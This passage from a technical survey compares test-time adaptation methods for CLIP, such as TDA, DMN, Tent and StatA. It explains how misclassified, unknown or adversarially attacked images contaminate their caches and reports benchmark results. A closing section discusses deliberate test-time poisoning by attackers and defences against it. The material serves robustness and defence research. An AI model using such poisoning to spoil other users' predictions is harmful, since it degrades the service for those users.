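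$$z'_c = z_c + \sum_{i} 2\exp\bigl(-5\,(1-\cos(v,v_i))\bigr)$$

Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024) chose the constants 2 and 5 because these values gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet (*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models (Appendix)*).

Suppose CLIP has confidently misclassified three grey cats as foxes, and they fill the three "fox" slots in TDA's cache. For an image of another grey cat, CLIP produces logits of 25 for "cat", 24 for "fox" and 22 for "dog", so CLIP alone would classify it correctly. The image's cosine similarity is 0.9 to each of the misclassified cats, 0.8 to each of the three cats of other colours stored under "cat", and 0.7 to each of the three stored dogs. The cache therefore adds 3.6 to the logit for "fox", 2.2 to "cat" and 1.3 to "dog", and TDA predicts "fox" with 60% confidence. If the "fox" slots had held real foxes with a similarity of 0.7,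 TDA would have predicted "cat" with 85% confidence.

The misfiled cat images stay in the cache until they are replaced by images that CLIP labels "fox" with even lower entropy. TDA has no other way to correct the mistake. Its negative cache accepts only images with an entropy between 0.2 and 0.5, so images that CLIP mislabels with very high confidence never enter it.

Two features of TDA's design limit the damage. TDA takes its labels from unadapted CLIP, so a bad cache can't cause it to store more images under the wrong class. Each stored image also adds at most 2 logits to a score, so the three "fox" slots can't overturn a lead of more than 6. Tent has neither limit, because it changes the model that makes the next prediction. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, a few unknown images that passed its filter were enough to spoil its later decisions.

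TDA stores some wrong labels in its cache even when the test stream is normal. On ImageNet, Karmanov and colleagues found that 90.3% of the stored labels were correct with three slots per class and 86.6% with six. They attribute the lower accuracy of larger caches to these accumulated wrong labels.

### Streams with unknown or attacked images

Sheng and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by running the online methods with and without unusual images in the stream. The table gives the change in average accuracy on normal images, in percentage points, for CLIP with the ResNet-50 encoder on the ten fine-grained datasets. The last two columns give accuracy on EuroSAT alone.

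| Method | Unknown classes added | Attacked images added | Attacked images, without EuroSAT | EuroSAT, normal stream | EuroSAT, attacked images added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.07% | 23.07% |
| TDA | −0.35 | −1.60 | −0.65 | 33.28% | 23.12% |
| DMN, one view | −0.10 | −1.94 | +0.17 | 35.78% | 14.83% |
| DMN, many views | +0.10 | −0.18 | +0.37 | 32.91% | 27.73% |
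| OnZeta | −1.20 | −1.81 | −1.63 | 31.48% | 28.08% |
| BoostAdapter | −0.13 | −1.37 | −0.51 | 34.57% | 25.46% |
| DPE | −2.07 | −0.21 | −0.52 | 24.70% | 27.24% |
| ECALP | −0.31 | −1.44 | −1.48 | 31.36% | 30.20% |
| DynaPrompt | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 22.26% | 21.66% |

(The benchmark prints DynaPrompt's two averages for the attack test in the wrong order. Its results on the ten datasets average 56.87% without attacked images and 56.77% with them.)

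Unknown classes did little harm to most methods. The exceptions were OnZeta, which lost its whole gain over zero-shot CLIP, and DPE, which lost 2.07 points. Unknown images presumably distort OnZeta's count of how often each class comes up. DPE's loss may reflect a general instability, because it already performed poorly before any unknown images were added. With half the classes removed from the candidate list, its accuracy on Pets was 68.0%, compared with 84.9% for zero-shot CLIP.

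Five of the eight methods (counting DMN's two versions separately) lose more than one point when the stream contains attacked images, but much of this is due to EuroSAT. Without EuroSAT, only OnZeta and ECALP lose more than a point, and DMN with one view gains slightly. On EuroSAT, one-view DMN drops by 21 points, to far below zero-shot CLIP, and TDA loses almost exactly as much as its memory had added.

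Sheng and colleagues' explanation, that attacked images enter the memory, is plausible for TDA because CLIP is often very confident about such images, and TDA favors high-confidence images when filling its memory. They didn't test this directly by counting the attacked images in the memories. The explanation also doesn't show why the loss was so severe on EuroSAT. EuroSAT has only 30 positive slots for about 8,000 images, so attacked images could easily fill them all, but Food101 also has far more images than slots, and TDA lost only 0.1 points there.

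About half the DTD images in this test had presumably been attacked. DTD has 1,692 test images, but every accuracy listed for it is a multiple of 1/834, so only about half the images counted as normal. Most real streams would contain far fewer attacked images, but the harm would not necessarily shrink in proportion. If one in a hundred EuroSAT test images were attacked, that would still be about 80 images, more than enough to fill TDA's positive slots.

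Each attack was designed only to get its own image misclassified, which made the test mild in one respect. If CLIP classifies an attacked cat image as a fox, the image's vector may no longer be close to that of an ordinary cat image, so it may have little effect on how later cat images are classified.

DMN did much better on EuroSAT with many views of each image than with one. Altering an image weakens an attack, so a memory built from many altered views may store vectors that are less misleading.

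### Whether forgetting is better

Episodic methods such as TPT reset after every image, which prevents contamination from other images but also prevents learning from them. With unknown classes in the stream, ECALP classified 64.4% of the normal images correctly, BoostAdapter 64.0% and TDA 63.2%. The best episodic method in the comparable test, C-TPT, reached 62.6%. If unknown classes are the only problem, avoiding contamination is therefore not a good enough reason to choose an episodic method.

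Attacked images in the stream narrow the difference. Among the online methods, DMN with many views gained the most over zero-shot CLIP on normal images, at 1.8 points, followed by ECALP at 1.6. DMN with one view and OnZeta fell slightly below zero-shot CLIP. TPT gains 2.0 points on the full datasets and would keep that gain whatever else the stream contained.

An unknown image can still harm an episodic method while the method is processing that image. Cao and colleagues tested methods with unknown classes and scored them by the harmonic mean of accuracy on known images and the share of unknown images rejected. TPT scored slightly lower than unadapted CLIP on most datasets. The gap was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on Food101, compared with 7.1 and 15.2 for Tent. Both methods adapted only to images that passed a confidence filter, so the comparison suggests that carrying changes forward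 does far more damage than adapting to the occasional unknown image.

### Batches with few of the classes

Like unknown and attacked images, unevenly distributed ones can harm a memory. For example, the patches cut from a satellite photograph may show only forest and crops, although the user has listed ten kinds of land use. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) tested such cases on ImageNet and the ten fine-grained datasets, using CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder.

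Their first experiment concerns *transductive* methods, which classify a whole batch together and use the similarities between its images. Each batch contained images from a limited number of classes, but the methods still had to choose from the full list of candidate classes. They processed each batch separately and averaged the results over 1,000 batches. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was 65.2%.

| Images in batch | Classes present | Dirichlet | ZLaP | TransCLIP | StatA |
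|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 1–4 | 68.5% | 27.5% | 38.9% | 70.4% |
| 64 | 2–10 | 70.3% | 35.2% | 40.4% | 69.3% |
| 64 | 5–25 | 67.5% | 44.7% | 42.7% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 5–25 | 64.4% | 41.5% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 25–50 | 45.3% | 52.2% | 62.0% | 69.8% |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | 33.6% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 69.0% |
| Whole dataset | all | 29.5% | 66.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% |

These losses are far larger than any average loss in the mixed-stream tests. ZLaP, which spreads labels through a graph of similar images, falls 38 points below zero-shot CLIP when only one to four classes are present. TransCLIP falls by 26 points in the same setting, although it is the best method when a whole dataset arrives at once. It describes each class by the average and spread of its image vectors, and Zanella and colleagues point out that this kind of clustering favours groups of equal size. If all the images show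 cats, it tends to label some of them "fox" or "dog". The Dirichlet method has the opposite bias because it penalises the number of classes in use. It works well with a few classes but loses 36 points when all classes are present.

Zanella and colleagues' own method, StatA, keeps the centre of each class close to its text description until the batch supplies enough evidence to move it. With $n_c$ for the number of images currently assigned to class $c$ and $\bar v_c$ for their average vector, the centre is

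$$\mu_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c+1}\,\bar v_c + \frac{1}{n_c+1}\,t_c$$

In StatA, a class with no images keeps its text vector as its centre. One image moves the centre halfway to that image, and nine move it 90% of the way to their average. StatA adjusts the spread of each class in a similar way, and it alternates between reassigning images and updating the classes until the result settles.

StatA beat zero-shot CLIP by 2.2 to 5.1 points on average in all seven settings, but it lost 3.3 points on EuroSAT with 64 images and 5 to 25 classes. Under its formula, one misassigned image can also pull the centre of an absent class halfway towards that image. Zanella and colleagues found that a stronger pull towards the text helps when a batch has many images of few classes, but they kept its strength fixed because a user wouldn't know how many classes to expect.

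### Streams in which one class arrives at a time

A video shows the same action for many frames in a row. To imitate this, Zanella and colleagues built several kinds of image stream, split into batches of 128, that differed in how likely neighbouring images were to share a class. In the most extreme kind, all the images of one class arrived before the next class began. The researchers averaged accuracy over 100 streams of each kind.

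| Arrangement of classes | Tent | TDA | DMN | StatA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low correlation | 65.8% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Medium correlation | 65.5% | 67.1% | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| High correlation | 65.3% | 66.8% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| One class at a time | 64.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 69.1% |

Tent is the only method whose average accuracy falls below zero-shot CLIP's 65.2%, and this happens only when the classes arrive separately. The loss comes entirely from EuroSAT, where Tent's accuracy drops from 48.3% to 37.0%. Separating the classes also shrinks TDA's average gain from 2.5 points to 1.4 and DMN's from 2.0 to 0.6. DMN loses 7.4 points on Food101 despite its average gain.

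Zanella and colleagues write in their abstract that current methods "systematically compromise" CLIP's zero-shot robustness. That describes the transductive methods well, but it is too strong for TDA, which never lost more than 0.7 points on any dataset in these streams. TDA's separate slots for each class probably help, since a long run of cat images can't displace stored fox images. An early run of cats can still do harm if the fox slots are empty, because cats that CLIP mistakes for foxes fill them and stay there at least until real foxes arrive.

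StatA improves as the stream becomes more correlated, because each batch then has more images of each class it contains. As published, its algorithm restarts from the text descriptions on each run, so mistakes in one batch shouldn't affect the next. With low correlation, the setting closest to the usual tests, TDA was slightly more accurate than StatA. StatA also needs a batch of images, whereas Sheng and colleagues gave every online method one image at a time.

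MTA, which treats each image separately, scored 66.6% in all four streams. It matched TDA when the classes arrived one at a time and was less accurate in the other three.

### Deliberate contamination

An attacker could also submit images meant to spoil a system's later predictions for other people, which is known as test-time poisoning. Earlier work had shown that poisoned images can lower accuracy on harmless ones. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk for methods that update a model's weights. Su and colleagues argue that the risk may be overstated when an experiment gives the attacker unrealistic advantages. They question, for example, assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the model, whether the attacker can see harmless users' images, and when the poisoned images arrive.

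These assumptions apply differently to CLIP with a cache. Tent's weights change as it runs, so an outsider may not know the current model. TDA never changes CLIP, and anyone can download the public versions, so an outsider can more easily predict how TDA will label an image and whether it will store the image. But TDA limits the number of cache slots and each image's influence, which restricts the damage poisoned images can do. The benchmark's mixed streams don't measure the risk of poisoning.

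The most common defence is to store only selected images in the memory. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) chooses more reliable images for the cache and also adjusts the boundaries between classes as the stream changes. Confidence alone is a weak test of reliability. Cao and colleagues tried SoTTA, which updates the model only on the most confident images in its memory. When the unknown images were house numbers, it rejected 81.7% of them, more than Tent but far fewer than unadapted CLIP. On ImageNet it rejected 67.2% of the unknown images, 15 points fewer than unadapted CLIP. Attacked images are even harder to filter out by confidence. Storing an image only if the model's predictions agree across altered views of it should work better, but requires processing those views.

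*PTTA* (Ma, Li and Xiang) argues that discarding suspicious images wastes limited test data, and proposes purifying them so that the model can still learn from them. This could preserve more of the benefit of adaptation, but if purification fails, the model would update on a harmful image.

Another approach is to reduce the influence of each stored image. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* criticises caches for depending on a few stored images that may be wrong, and keeps only a prototype for each class. One mistake should have less influence on a prototype built from many images than on a cache with three slots. But the mistake is also harder to remove, because the prototype doesn't keep the individual images.

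Emptying the memory at intervals would limit how long any mistake could last. For TDA, this should lower accuracy only slightly at first. Karmanov and colleagues found that starting with empty caches lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points over the first 1% of ImageNet. The larger drawback is that the system has to collect useful images again, and an attacker who keeps submitting images can contaminate each new cache. Giving every user a separate memory would prevent one person's images from affecting another's predictions, but the system would then have fewer images to learn from for each user.
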